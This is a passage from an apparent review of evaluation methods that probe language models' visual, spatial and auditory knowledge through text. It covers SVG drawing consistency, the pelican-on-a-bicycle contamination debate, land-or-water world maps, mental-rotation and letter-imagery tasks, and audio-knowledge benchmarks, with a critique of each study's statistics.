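If a model's drawings come from memorised SVG files, they should change a lot when it has to draw in another format. Zhou and colleagues tested this by comparing drawings made independently from the same request. They shrank each picture to a 16-by-16 grid of grey squares and calculated the correlation between the 256 brightness values of one picture and those of another. A correlation of 1 means the pictures have the same pattern of light and dark, and 0 means the patterns are unrelated.

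Two SVG drawings of the same request had an average correlation of 0.66. When the two drawings were made with different tools, chosen from Canvas 2D, SVG and simple shapes, the average was 0.60. Astra also drew with a mouse in an ordinary paint program, without code, and those pictures had a correlation of 0.56 with the rest. Blender drawings had a lower correlation, 0.34. Drawings of different requests had a correlation of 0.01. In a small trial with ten requests and no visual feedback, the correlations were lower, between 0.42 and 0.49, but still far above those for unrelated pictures.

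This is decent evidence against the idea that Astra relies on memorised files in one format. Zhou and colleagues go further and suggest that Astra has an internal picture of the scene, which it draws with whichever tool it has. They support this with experiments on single pixels and imagined rooms.

Astra could produce these correlations without an internal picture, though, by following the same conventions each time, such as putting the sun in the upper corner, the product in the middle and the headline above it. Comparing drawings of different requests rules out only the conventions common to all pictures. It would help to also compare Astra's drawings with another model's drawings of the same request. If those agreed as well as Astra's drawings agree with each other, the agreement would reflect habits that models share, and there would be less reason to think that Astra has its own internal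 picture.

### Answering questions from drawing code

In 2024, GPT-4 could hardly recognise a sketch from its code. Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on Astra. They had it redraw 200 images as SVG, each before showing it the question about that image. In separate sessions, Astra then answered the multiple-choice question from the original image, from the SVG code alone, or from the picture rendered from that code.

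Astra was right 74.0% of the time with the original image, 69.0% with the code and 65.0% with the redrawn picture. Guessing among four options would give 25%. In one example, Astra counted three buttons in a photograph of clothing with four, but counted all four from the code, where each button was a separate mark.

The differences are too small to show that Astra reads code better than pictures. The code and the redrawn picture led to different results on only 30 questions, with the code right on 19 and the picture right on 11, a split that chance could easily produce. Chance could also easily produce the 30 to 20 split between the original image and the code. The code beat the original image in two subject areas, but these had only 23 and 25 questions.

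The experiment shows that Astra can get a good deal out of drawing code, which GPT-4 apparently could not. But Astra worked under easier conditions. It read code that it had written itself, possibly with helpful names for the parts, while GPT-4 read pen strokes that others had drawn. Astra had also seen the original image when it wrote the code. It was never tested on the questions alone, so it is unclear how many of its 138 correct answers needed the code.

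### The pelican on a bicycle

The best-known drawing test is meant as a joke. In *Pelicans on a bicycle*, Simon Willison (2024) gave 16 models the prompt "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, likes pelicans and was fairly sure that no such SVG files existed for models to train on. The early results were poor. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet drew two circles joined by a triangle, and gave the bird a banana-shaped beak.

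Then the test became famous, and its original advantage began to disappear. Willison published many examples, so the internet now contains plenty of SVG pelicans on bicycles. Steve Cosman set up a public collection of SVGs deliberately mislabelled as pelicans on bicycles, such as a bear on a snowboard. Willison (2026) welcomed the collection as an effort to pollute the training data. Developers also noticed the test, and Google's Jeff Dean promoted Gemini 3.1 Pro with an animated pelican on a bicycle, along with a frog on a penny-farthing and a giraffe in a tiny car (Willison, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, 2026).

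The developers may have trained their models specifically to draw the pelican. Willison (2025), in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, argued that they would get caught if they did, because anyone could ask for a different animal on a different vehicle and see the quality drop. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, had denied that OpenAI did this: "we do not hill climb on svg art". To hill climb is to keep adjusting a model to raise a particular score. The denial came before GPT-6, so it isn't evidence of how OpenAI trained Astra.

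In April 2026, a compressed version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, small enough to run on a laptop, drew a better pelican than Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus 4.7. Willison (2026) then tried a prompt he had held back for suspicious results, a flamingo on a unicycle. Qwen again made the better drawing, so training on that exact pelican is an unlikely explanation. Willison still doubted that the small model was more useful than Opus, so the result broke an earlier pattern in which better models tended to draw better pelicans.

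### Looking for a pelican advantage

In *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, Castillo (2026) checked for special training more thoroughly. Castillo combined eight animals with six vehicles and had seven models draw each of the 48 combinations three times, for 1,008 drawings in total. The models were from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek. Castillo doesn't report whether the models had trained on images, so the study tests for contamination, not for what models can learn from text. GPT-5.6 Luna rated the animal, the vehicle and the action in each drawing from 1 to 5, and Castillo averaged the three ratings.

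Pelicans came sixth out of eight animals, bicycles fifth out of six vehicles, and the pelican on a bicycle 42nd out of 48 combinations. A pelican may just be hard to draw, so Castillo used a regression to adjust for difficulty. Suppose pelicans on bicycles average 3.5 across all the models, and one developer's models generally score 0.2 above average. If those models aren't especially good at pelicans or bicycles, their pelican on a bicycle should score about 3.7. A score of 4.3 would be 0.6 higher than expected.

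None of the seven developers had a statistically significant boost for pelicans or for the famous combination. The largest boost for the combination was 0.35 points, for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Gemini 3.5 Flash drew bicycles 0.27 points better than expected, which would count as significant on its own. But Castillo ran 21 such tests, and about one in twenty would pass by luck even if there were no real effect.

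This is fair evidence against a large, obvious boost at a single developer, but there are several ways in which training could have escaped notice:

- The margins of error averaged about 0.6 points either way, so a smaller boost could go undetected.
- The regression compares each developer with the average of all seven. If all seven had trained on the pelican to a similar degree, the calculation would have treated the improvement as part of how easy the pelican is to draw. The poor raw ranking makes this less likely but doesn't exclude it.
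- Castillo did not check whether Luna would give the same drawing the same rating twice.
- A developer that trained its model to write better SVG in general would improve every combination at once.

The last possibility matters most for finding untrained abilities. *VectorGym* (2026) lists public collections of up to 2.3 million SVG drawings, some of them made to teach models to turn text or images into SVG. In October 2026 Willison named Google as the only developer whose staff were known to have invested in SVG. Others may have done so quietly. If a model was trained to draw in SVG, a good drawing of a pelican shows that it can apply a trained skill to a new subject.

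Castillo also looked at whether the scenes seemed memorised. All 21 drawings of a pelican on a bicycle faced right, which was true of no other combination. But 60% of all the drawings faced right, as did 81% of those with bicycles and 78% of those with pelicans, which weakens this as evidence of memorisation. Models from seven developers drew the same composition without sharing an internal picture, which is a good reason for caution about the agreement between Astra's drawings.

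### What a fresh prompt can rule out

Fresh prompts are still the easiest defence against contamination. If a model draws a good pelican on a bicycle but a terrible flamingo on a unicycle, its developer probably trained it on the pelican, or its training data included a close copy. If both drawings are good, memorisation of the pelican drawing is an unlikely explanation. A new prompt works properly only once, because later models can train on it after it is published. A private grid of animal and vehicle combinations lasts longer than a single prompt and also gives some idea of how hard each animal and vehicle is to draw.

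The prompts also need careful wording. Castillo's grid included animals on a "plane", and the models often drew a flat surface instead of an aircraft. A second AI model found no vehicle in 25 of the 168 plane drawings. Planes ranked last of the six vehicles, partly because of this ambiguity, and Castillo later wished the word had been "airplane".

By November 2026, asking for a pelican on a bicycle no longer separated the strongest models very well. Every Gemini 4 version Willison tried drew a recognisable one, even at the lowest effort setting. Willison had begun to ask instead for a three-dimensional animation in which the city of Yonkers stands up as a giant robot and stomps around New York. Harder requests restore the differences between models, but the format remains just as familiar.

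To make it hard for a model to succeed by recall, an evaluator has to change the drawing format as well as the subject, as Nedungadi and colleagues did when they invented their own drawing commands. The model can still use what it learned from images, so its training history matters as much as the prompt. Tencent's Hy4 Preview, from August 2026, accepts text but no images, and it drew Willison a white pelican with its webbed feet on the pedals of a red bicycle. That comes closer to the original puzzle than anything Astra drew. But a model that accepts only text may still have trained on SVG files, or on rewards from a second model that graded its rendered drawings. In the second case, it would have learned from pictures without ever receiving one, and a list of its training modalities would not show this.

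## Tests of maps, pictures and spatial imagination through text answers

A model may draw well in SVG because it was trained on a lot of SVG. An evaluator can avoid this problem by asking the model thousands of short questions, each about a single point, and assembling the answers into a picture that the model is never shown.

### A map made from 16,200 questions

*How does a blind model see the earth?* (August 2025), by a blogger who signs as "henry", uses this method to see what language models know about the shapes of the continents. Henry laid a grid over the globe, gave models the latitude and longitude of each point, and told them to answer only "Land" or "Water". Most of the maps have one point for every two degrees in each direction, or 180 × 90 = 16,200 points. Henry asked about each point separately, so a model could not check one answer against another.

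Henry shaded the map using the probabilities that each model gave to its possible next tokens. Suppose the point is 40° N, 4° W, in central Spain. A model gives "Land" a probability of 0.60 and "Water" 0.15, and spreads the remaining 0.25 over other replies. Henry ignored the other replies and rescaled the two that mattered so that they added up to 1:

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80

The pixel is then 80% of the way from the colour for water to the colour for land. A model that gave "Land" a probability of 0.06 and "Water" 0.015 would produce the same pixel, even though it would nearly always reply with something else. The maps therefore show which answer a model favours, but not how reliably it would answer the question.

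Anthropic's interface doesn't provide these probabilities, so Henry asked its models each question four times and counted the answers. That allows only five shades, and a point where the model's probability of land is 0.80 would come out as certain land about 41% of the time. Claude Opus was so expensive that Henry asked it only once per point.

### Size and post-training

Alibaba's text-only Qwen 2.5 models show the clearest progression. The smallest, with 500 million parameters, answered as if the whole planet were land. A model three times that size put more land in the northeast of the map than in the southwest. The 7-billion-parameter model's map had smooth blobs roughly where the Americas, Eurasia and Oceania should be. The next model up produced a recognisable Africa and South America, and the maps from larger models had sharper edges.

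Some of the best maps came from models trained on images, such as GPT-4.1. But Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a text-only model, produced coastlines that Henry considered about as sharp. Henry doubted that image training had helped GPT-4.1 much, and suspected that OpenAI had trained it on synthetic geographical data. Henry judged the maps by eye and deliberately didn't score them, but the Llama result is good reason to think that a model can produce a detailed map without training on pictures.

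Post-training, the further training that turns a next-token predictor into an assistant or a specialist, sometimes changed the maps greatly. A version of Qwen 2.5 specialised for code produced a much worse map than the general model. A fine-tuned version of Llama 405B gave more extreme probabilities. The map from one of OpenAI's chat versions differed so much from that of a related model that Henry asked readers for explanations. One replied that it looked as if somebody had turned up the contrast and added a bias towards land.

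If that reader is right, the chat version may have lost less knowledge than its map suggests. Suppose post-training multiplies the odds of "Land" by six everywhere. A patch of sea that used to score 0.20 now scores 0.60, so the map shows it as probably land, while a patch of land rises from 0.80 to 0.96. The sea still scores lower than the land, so an evaluator could recover the coastline by raising the cut-off. An evaluator who recorded only the model's one-word answers would see both patches as land.

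### Where the map might come from

One reader objected that the training data must include public tables of coordinates, such as GeoNames and OpenStreetMap, so the maps may only show patterns from those tables. Henry replied that nobody outside the companies can be sure what is in the data, but that this exact question is very unlikely to be there. Henry also noted that the small models' mistaken maps show land as large smooth ellipses, and took this as a sign of some internal notion of geographical distance. If the models had memorised places one by one, Henry argued, the maps should have spikes of land around big cities, which people write about most.

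The smoothness is good evidence against memorising individual points, but weaker evidence for a notion of distance on the globe. As another reader noted, coordinates are easy to interpolate. A system that has learned that 15° N, 12° E and 15° N, 14° E are land can predict that the point between them is land too, without any information about Niger. One of the Qwen maps also has a cross where the latitude and longitude are the same number, so the digits evidently affected the answer independently of the place.

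A reader tried what3words, a system that labels every small square on Earth with three unrelated words, so that the labels of neighbouring squares have nothing in common. Given the words for a square in Westminster, GPT-5 searched the web, found nothing and answered that the square was probably in the sea. The model could certainly have said that Westminster is on land, but it couldn't work out that the words referred to a place there.

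The objection is about where the knowledge came from, but an evaluator wants to find out whether the model has it. A text-only model that learned the shape of a coastline from tables of coordinates still has that knowledge. Probes are the way to test whether the model stores anything like a map, and researchers have used them to read latitude and longitude from models' internal activity.

### What other prompts brought out

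Several readers thought the maps underestimated what the models knew. A person who can sketch Italy from memory would probably struggle to say whether 42° N, 14° E is on land, and a model might too.

In March 2023, one reader asked GPT-4 to draw individual countries by writing code for p5.js, a JavaScript drawing library. The drawings suggested that GPT-4 knew more about the relative positions of landmasses than Henry's map showed. The results also varied with the prompt. One attempt at Australia was a blob, but another placed its parts much better. When a different reader asked models to fill in the whole world map within one conversation, however, the results were messy.

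An earlier test, *GPT4GEO* (2023), used a third format. It asked GPT-4 for the elevation at ten evenly spaced points along each of three straight lines across the Alps and northern Italy. Judged against satellite data, GPT-4's answers showed a good sense of the terrain. A land-or-water question could not have shown this, because every point on a mountain gets the same answer. GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 were probably both trained on images, so these comparisons bear on how to elicit knowledge, not on what a model can learn from text alone. Each format gives a lower bound on what the model knows, so the evaluator should use the highest.

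### The Mona Lisa, one pixel at a time

Zhou and colleagues used the same method for pictures in their October 2026 study of GPT-6 Astra, which reads images and was presumably trained on them. They told Astra to picture an image on a canvas of 128 by 128 pixels and report the colour of one pixel, and they repeated this in a separate session for each of the 16,384 pixels.

For the Mona Lisa, the assembled answers show a pale oval face with no distinct features, framed by dark hair, above a dark torso with a lighter patch where the hands should be. When the researchers repeated a question, Astra gave exactly the same colour only 2–38% of the time, depending on the subject, though the answers usually differed by only about 10 steps on a scale of 255. Across five subjects, the pattern of light and dark correlated at 0.51 to 0.88 with Astra's ordinary Canvas 2D drawings of the same subjects.

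Zhou and colleagues count this as more evidence that Astra has an internal picture. The sessions share the model's weights, which clearly contain the rough layout of the Mona Lisa. But a short verbal description would be enough to produce the same result. A model can infer that pixel (64, 40) is probably skin from the description of a pale face near the top centre with dark hair around it. The other published examples, a sunset over the sea, a red apple on a white table, and a peace sign on a wall, also have conventional layouts.

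### Rooms that the model furnished itself

A better test would use a scene with no standard layout. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues gave Astra a room type, a rough shape and a list of 7 to 14 pieces of furniture for each of 30 rooms. Astra had to choose an arrangement and keep to it, imagine standing in the middle, and draw the wall it faced as SVG. It then made six quarter and half turns, drawing the view after each, and finished with a floor plan. Some turns brought it back to walls it had already drawn, so the researchers could check whether the same furniture was still there.

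They also varied what Astra could look back at. In some runs they replaced its earlier drawings with one-line notes that a drawing had been there, and in others they replaced the furniture list as well. In the last condition, each view came from a fresh call that received only the furniture list and the history of turns.

| What Astra could look back at | Same pieces on returning to a wall | Pieces on the wall given in the floor plan | Left-to-right order matches the plan |
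|---|---|---|---|
| Its own drawings | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Drawings removed | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Drawings and list removed | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Fresh call for each view | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Chance | not given | 0.31 | 0.50 |

When Astra could not see its earlier drawings, it still put 99% of the pieces on the wall where its floor plan placed them, compared with 31% by chance. The exact positions shifted, so it was redrawing the views rather than copying them. The outlines of the pieces matched perfectly on each return to a view when Astra could see its earlier drawings, but their overlap was 0.71 when it could not.

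This looks like Astra imagining the room, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it may have relied on written notes instead. Astra reasons in hidden text before it answers, and the conversation retained that reasoning when the drawings disappeared. It may have written something like "sofa on the north wall, lamp to its left" at the start and reread it each time. Keeping such notes is useful, but a text-only model could do it too.

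The fresh calls don't settle the question. Without notes, they matched the floor plan no better than chance, but they had no way of knowing which arrangement an earlier call had chosen. They do help to interpret the Mona Lisa test. Separate sessions agree when the weights already determine the answer, but not when the model has to make something up.

### Letters that turn into umbrellas

Psychologists have long used a test of imagination that needs only words. In an example that Ronald Finke, Steven Pinker and Martha Farah published in 1989, a person imagines a capital D, rotates it 90 degrees to the left, then attaches a capital J to the bottom centre. The result looks like an umbrella. Many psychologists believed that people could solve such tasks only by forming a mental picture.

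In *Artificial Phantasia*, McCarty and Morales (2025) gave 60 of these tasks to language models and to 100 people. They took 12 from the 1989 study and invented the other 48, including a computer mouse made from an S, a C, a horizontal line and a D. Each person heard 15 tasks as audio recordings and was not allowed to draw. Many of the shapes look like more than one thing, so 376 other people rated how well each answer described the finished picture, from 1 to 5. These raters gave high marks to some answers that merely repeated the letters, such as "bd", so McCarty and Morales also rated every answer themselves and averaged the two scores.

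| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 3.35 |
| o3-Pro | 3.31 |
| o3 | 3.13 |
| People | 2.85 |
| o3, generating images | 2.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.65 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 2.04 |
| Qwen 3 VL | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.58 |

McCarty and Morales conclude that Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and the o3 family beat people, but the result for o3 itself doesn't meet their own statistical standard. Because they made 18 comparisons with people, they divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by 18, which gives 0.0028. The p-value for o3 was 0.0067. Those for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and o3-Pro were all well below the threshold. However, the calculation treats repeated runs of a model on the same 60 tasks as independent answers, which makes every result look somewhat more certain than it is.

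People answered "I don't know" 54 times, and the models never gave that answer. Even if each of those answers got the lowest score, they would have lowered the human average by only about 0.07, so the models' greater tendency to guess explains little of the gap.

GPT-5's score depended heavily on how much it reasoned before answering. It averaged 2.04 with minimal reasoning, 2.53 with low, 2.97 with medium and 3.35 with high. The weights were the same throughout, so an evaluator who tested only minimal reasoning would have concluded that GPT-5 was far worse than people at a task where it is better. The elicitation gap is at least 1.31 points on a scale that spans four points.

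When o3 had to generate and modify an actual image at each step, its average score fell from 3.13 to 2.77. Image generators often make mistakes when they have to combine parts precisely, and working from a wrong picture is probably worse than working without one. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored about 2 with or without images, and their scores did not change significantly.

The human results suggest that the task doesn't require mental pictures, so a model's success may not mean that it forms them. One of the 100 participants reported having no mental imagery and got the fifth-highest score. Across the group, participants with more vivid imagery did no better, and if anything slightly worse. Some people apparently solve these tasks with words or with a sense of where things are, and a language model might do the same.

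### What the text-only models' poor scores mean

The models that beat people all accept images, and their developers disclose little about how they trained them. Evidence on whether a model can do these tasks without being trained on images therefore has to come from the open models. McCarty and Morales tested DeepSeek R1, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen 3, which take only text, and Qwen 3 VL, which also takes images. None of them reached the human average.

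Lack of image training may not explain Qwen 3's low score, because Qwen 3 VL did train on images and scored only 1.99. The 0.41-point difference between the two models was not statistically significant (p = 0.109), though with only 60 tasks the test could easily have missed a real effect. GPT-5, a much stronger model that also takes images, scored about the same as Qwen 3 VL when it had little chance to reason, so weak reasoning alone can produce a score this low.

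A larger comparison also found little difference between text-only and image-trained models. *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 3,892 spatial questions written entirely in text, most of them made by converting scenes into detailed descriptions with distances and angles. The text-only Qwen2.5-72B scored 42.6%, and its image-trained counterpart, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored 45.5%. The 3-billion-parameter versions scored 34.8% and 35.5%, respectively. Guessing would score about 27%.

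Image training may still change how a model works on such problems. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the internal activity of Chameleon-7B, a multimodal model, that separates text from images. Removing it lowered the model's accuracy at following written directions by 27.6 points and raised its accuracy on logic problems by 5.6. Removing the same direction from LLaMA-7B, a comparable text-only model, lowered accuracy on the written directions by only about 2 points. Chameleon evidently relied on something related to vision even when reading plain text, though a model can come to rely on a new method without getting much better results.

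### Stacks of cubes

The same generation of models looks much weaker in *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (Hayashi and Hirata, 2026), which used 40 picture puzzles from an existing test. Each puzzle shows a small stack of cubes and three alternatives, and the task is to pick the alternative that can't be the original stack seen from another angle. GPT-5.2, which accepts images, got 50% right, compared with about 79% for people and 33% expected from guessing.

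Hayashi and Hirata suspected that GPT-5.2 had trouble maintaining a representation of a three-dimensional object, so they gave it a tool that turned the object in response to commands such as "left:30" and returned a picture of the new view. Over ten runs, the model's accuracy was between 50% and 62.5%. The researchers tried several other prompts, including one that told it to keep turning the object until the views matched, but none raised its accuracy above 62.5%. In its explanations, the model mostly described the stacks in words, counting cubes and naming parts, and the researchers never saw it confirm a match by turning one object into the position of another.

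In a variant, the tool could also reset an object to a standard position, so two identical stacks would look identical. Accuracy rose to between 85% and 97.5%. GPT-5.2 could therefore compare two aligned pictures quite well, but it couldn't align them itself.

A smaller test by Hayashi and Hirata suggests why. They showed GPT-5.2 two pictures of the same object, with the second turned by 15 degrees, and asked which way it had turned. They tried six directions. GPT-5.2's only correct answer was "right", which it gave four times out of six, so even that success may be luck. A model that can't tell which way an object has turned will have great difficulty steering it towards a target.

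### Why the two tests disagree

GPT-5 beats people at working out what object a set of letters forms when they are moved and combined, such as an umbrella, but its successor can't tell left from right when a stack of cubes moves. The most important difference is probably the input. In the letter task, a sentence specifies every part and movement, so the model doesn't have to interpret a picture, and its training text includes many descriptions of what letters look like. In the cube task, the model first has to work out a three-dimensional shape and its orientation from a flat picture, and the 15-degree test shows that it can fail before it has to imagine anything.

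The letter task is also two-dimensional, and it accepts several answers. A model that gets the layout slightly wrong but still places something round on top of something pointed may still answer "ice cream", and the raters may agree. In the cube task, one misplaced block makes a different object.

Models also struggle with rotation when the problem is entirely in words, so the input doesn't fully explain their errors. In the part of Guo and colleagues' test that asks for mental rotation of abstract coordinates, people scored 68%, Gemini 3 Flash 45%, and DeepSeek-V3.2, which takes only text, 37% when it reasoned first. Guessing would score 25%. However, the same models scored 89% and 86% on planning a route through a described space.

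*How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) tested whether text-only models could track a viewpoint through a series of rotations described in words, and found that accuracy fell as the number of rotations increased. Qwen2.5-32B got 89% after two rotations and 62% after five. When Qwen3-32B reasoned first, it got 81% after two rotations but 39% after five, compared with 56% after five without reasoning. An evaluator needs to test models both with and without reasoning, even though more reasoning usually helps elicit an ability.

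### Later models

Models released since then have improved at answering questions about pictured scenes. In *MultiView-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can combine several views of a scene, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 7% on the real-world part and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 51%. In *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026), GPT-5 got 57% of the rotation questions right and GPT-6 Astra got 72% right.

Models that take images as input still fail most tasks that require turning an object to match a target. In *RoTA-Bench*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed models the silhouette of a target and a solid object in a different position. The model had to choose rotations, looking at the result after each one, until the object's silhouette overlapped the target by at least 90%. Twenty students together completed the set of 100 tasks four times and never failed. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 17 tasks, GPT-6 Astra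 on 10, and Claude Opus 5 on none.

The failures resemble those that Hayashi and Hirata found. About 59% of the time, Sol chose a direction that could bring the object closer to the correct position, compared with 54% for random choices and 84% for the students. It was better at choosing how far to turn once it had a useful direction. It also tended to make moves that improved the silhouette but turned the object further from the correct position.

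An evaluator could reasonably treat these scores as an upper bound for the models alone, with this interface and this number of attempts, but one extra tool might let the models exceed it. Ma and colleagues also ran a simple program that had access to the object's distance from its correct position and always picked the rotation that reduced this distance most. It solved all 100 tasks. A model would need a source for that information, but specialised vision networks can already supply part of it. Hayashi and Hirata used one called VGGT, trained to work out camera positions from photographs, to find the rotation between two views of a cube stack. It was right in 41 of 80 cases, while GPT-5.2, turning the stack step by step with its tool, was right in 14.

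## Tests of knowledge about sound through text

A sentence can describe a stack of cubes exactly by listing each cube's position, but people rarely describe sounds that precisely. They write that a dog barked or that a violin sounded warm, without giving the frequency or volume. If text-only models learn about sound from such writing, they should be able to match noises to their sources but be much worse at comparing the noises.

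### Higher, longer or louder

*AuditoryBench++* (Ok, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 6,732 written questions about sound. In most of them, the model had to pick the higher, longer or louder of two sounds. In others, it had to match a word such as "meow" to one of four animals. The remaining 75 described a scene and asked what its sounds implied.

| Type of question | Always giving the most common answer | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-Omni 30B |
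|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher pitch | 52.1% | 52.4% | 57.2% | 62.4% |
| Longer | 56.1% | 55.8% | 53.7% | 54.3% |
| Louder | 57.3% | 46.3% | 50.1% | 53.5% |
| Animal sound | 26.7% | 56.3% | 72.4% | 73.1% |
| Described scene | 25.3% | 69.3% | 72.0% | 73.3% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-30B are text-only models, while Qwen3-Omni was also trained on audio. All three did well on animals and scenes and poorly on comparisons.

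What people write down explains most of this. "Meow" appears next to "cat" in many children's books, but few people have written about whether an oboe can play higher than a trombone. The scene questions are even easier because the text already describes the sounds, and the model only has to interpret them.

Contamination might also have helped the models with the animal questions. Many of the test's questions come from an earlier test in *AudioBERT* (Ok, Yoo and Lee, 2024), which took some of its animal sounds from a list on Wikipedia. But the pitch questions also come from a Wikipedia page, on the ranges of musical instruments, and the models did badly on those. Training on the page is apparently not enough when a question requires a comparison that the page doesn't make.

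The loudness and duration scores are harder to interpret. Ok and colleagues decided which of two things was louder by measuring the peak volume in collections of recordings. Peak volume depends on where the microphone was placed as well as the source, so a model could answer correctly that thunder is louder than a cat and still be marked wrong. The results include no human scores, which would have shown how much of the problem lies in the questions. Qwen3-Omni, which was trained on a lot of audio, also scored lower on both tests than it would have by always giving the most common answer.

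The low pitch scores are not a good upper bound either. Qwen2.5 7B, another text-only model, got 42.5% of the pitch questions right, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. Reversing all its answers would have given it up to 57.5%, so it had some relevant information but applied it backwards. After ordinary fine-tuning, the same model scored 75.3%. For their own method, Ok and colleagues took training examples from pitch comparisons that shared no sound sources with the test. If the ordinary fine-tuning used those examples too, it could not have taught the model the answers, so it must have either brought out what the model already knew about the instruments or taught it a rule such as "smaller instruments sound higher". Either way, the score before fine-tuning underestimated what Qwen2.5 could do after a little training on text by over 30 points.

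### When the question supplies the numbers

An older study got far better results on pitch and loudness. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate how similar two stimuli were, and compared the ratings with people's. The stimuli covered pitch, loudness, spoken consonants, timbre (the quality that makes a violin sound different from a flute), colour and taste.

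GPT-4's pitch ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings. The best model's correlation was 0.89 for loudness, 0.57 for consonants and 0.42 for timbre. For pitch and consonants, the researchers also measured how well one half of the human raters agreed with the other half. Those correlations were 0.90 and 0.46, so GPT-4 did about as well as could be expected given how much the raters disagreed.

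These results don't contradict those of Ok and colleagues, because the tasks differ in what the model has to supply. Marjieh and colleagues specified each stimulus in text, and a pitch or loudness can be given as one number. The loudness tones ranged from 71.1 to 74.6 decibels, so a model could produce sensible ratings by subtracting one decibel value from the other. Timbre has no such number, and it had the lowest correlation. A model comparing an oboe with a trombone, however, has to come up with the numbers itself.

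Subtraction can't explain all of the models' ratings, though. The ratings generally fell as two notes got further apart, but jumped when the notes were exactly 12 semitones, or one octave, apart. People also hear notes an octave apart as especially similar. The models probably learned this from writing about music, where the two notes share a letter name and have frequencies in a ratio of two to one, but it is still knowledge about how things sound.

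Each prompt gave the models three real human ratings as examples. GPT-4 had also trained on images, but its advantage over the other models was about as large for pitch as for colour. Marjieh and colleagues therefore attribute the improvement to richer text.

### Two thousand questions and a problem with rhyme

Developers usually build a model that can process audio by adding an audio encoder to an existing language model. Knowing in advance which language models are worth adapting would save money. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *How Auditory Knowledge in LLM Backbones Shapes Audio Language Models*, tried to identify them by testing 12 open text-only models in three ways, with five proprietary models for comparison.

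The researchers began with AKB-2000, a set of 2,000 written multiple-choice questions in 48 subcategories, from everyday noises to music theory and recording technology. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote candidate questions, and the researchers kept those that two people with a background in audio both approved.

The same three models then scored between 94% and 96%. Lu and colleagues treat this as a rough ceiling, because a model is likely to do well on questions it helped to write. Gemini 2.5 Pro also takes audio as input, so its score would not show what a model can learn from text alone even if somebody else had written the questions. Guessing would score 25%, and the open models ranged from 45.9% for Llama 2 7B to 86.4% for Phi-4 14B.

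The open models' five worst subcategories were:

| Subcategory | Average of 12 open models |
|---|---|
| Phonetics and phonology | 60.2% |
| Stress and emphasis | 58.3% |
| Music theory | 52.9% |
| Syllables and stress | 49.1% |
| Rhyme | 48.7% |

Most of the models failed on questions as easy as whether "cat" and "hat" rhyme. Four of the five subcategories depend on pronunciation, which spelling often obscures. For example, "flour" and "flower" sound the same, but they mostly appear in different contexts in a text-only model's training data.

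This limitation of training on text alone may be less fundamental than Lu and colleagues claim, because the gap shrinks in stronger text-only models. Phi-4 14B scored 79.3% on the broader phonetic category, 7 points below its own average, while Llama 3 8B was almost 18 points below its average. Text also includes information about pronunciation, such as pronouncing dictionaries, and Liao and Shi's probe could usually detect rhymes from the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the wrong answers may come from models that have the information but don't use it.

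Newer models do much better at music theory than older ones. A blogger's informal test, *Testing LLMs on Undergraduate Music Theory*, consists of 12 deliberately difficult questions about spelling chords, including one whose answer contains an F triple sharp. GPT-4.1 scored 16% and Claude Sonnet 4, without reasoning, scored 0%, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100% and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91%. The post doesn't cover what the models had trained on, and reasoning probably accounts for some of the improvement. But a student can spell a chord without hearing it, by counting letters and semitones, so a perfect score is evidence of skill with written rules, not of knowing what the chord sounds like.

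### Captions and connectors

For their second test, Lu and colleagues took 1,000 multiple-choice questions from each of two existing tests, MMAU and MMAR, which cover recordings of speech, music and other sounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a detailed description of each recording, and a language model answered the question from the description alone.

With this method, Qwen3 8B scored 66.8% on MMAU and 62.0% on MMAR. Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni, which take the recordings as input, scored 58.6% and 56.7% on MMAR. Gemini did almost as well on MMAU from its own descriptions (70.9%) as from the recordings (71.6%). A text-only model with a captioning tool can therefore do much of what these tests require without further training.

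The third test gave the language models audio input. Lu and colleagues used a small adapter, called a connector, to join eight of the open models to the encoder of Whisper, a speech-recognition network. They trained only the connector and froze the encoder and the language model, meaning that they kept the weights of both fixed. A frozen language model can't make up for gaps in its knowledge by learning about sound during training.

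The researchers trained the connector on the language model's own answers. They first gave the language model a written description of a recording, along with a prompt about it, and collected its response. They then replaced the description with the recording and adjusted the connector until the system gave the same response. They used 404 hours of speech, 329 hours of other sounds and 144 hours of music.

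| Model | AKB-2000 | MMAU from descriptions | MMAU from audio | MMAR from audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 86.4% | 62.9% | 61.1% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 85.1% | 66.2% | 66.2% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 82.0% | 66.3% | 62.9% | 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80.7% | 64.5% | 66.6% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 79.0% | 66.8% | 61.7% | 53.0% |
| Phi-4-mini 4B | 70.0% | 56.1% | 61.0% | 44.2% |
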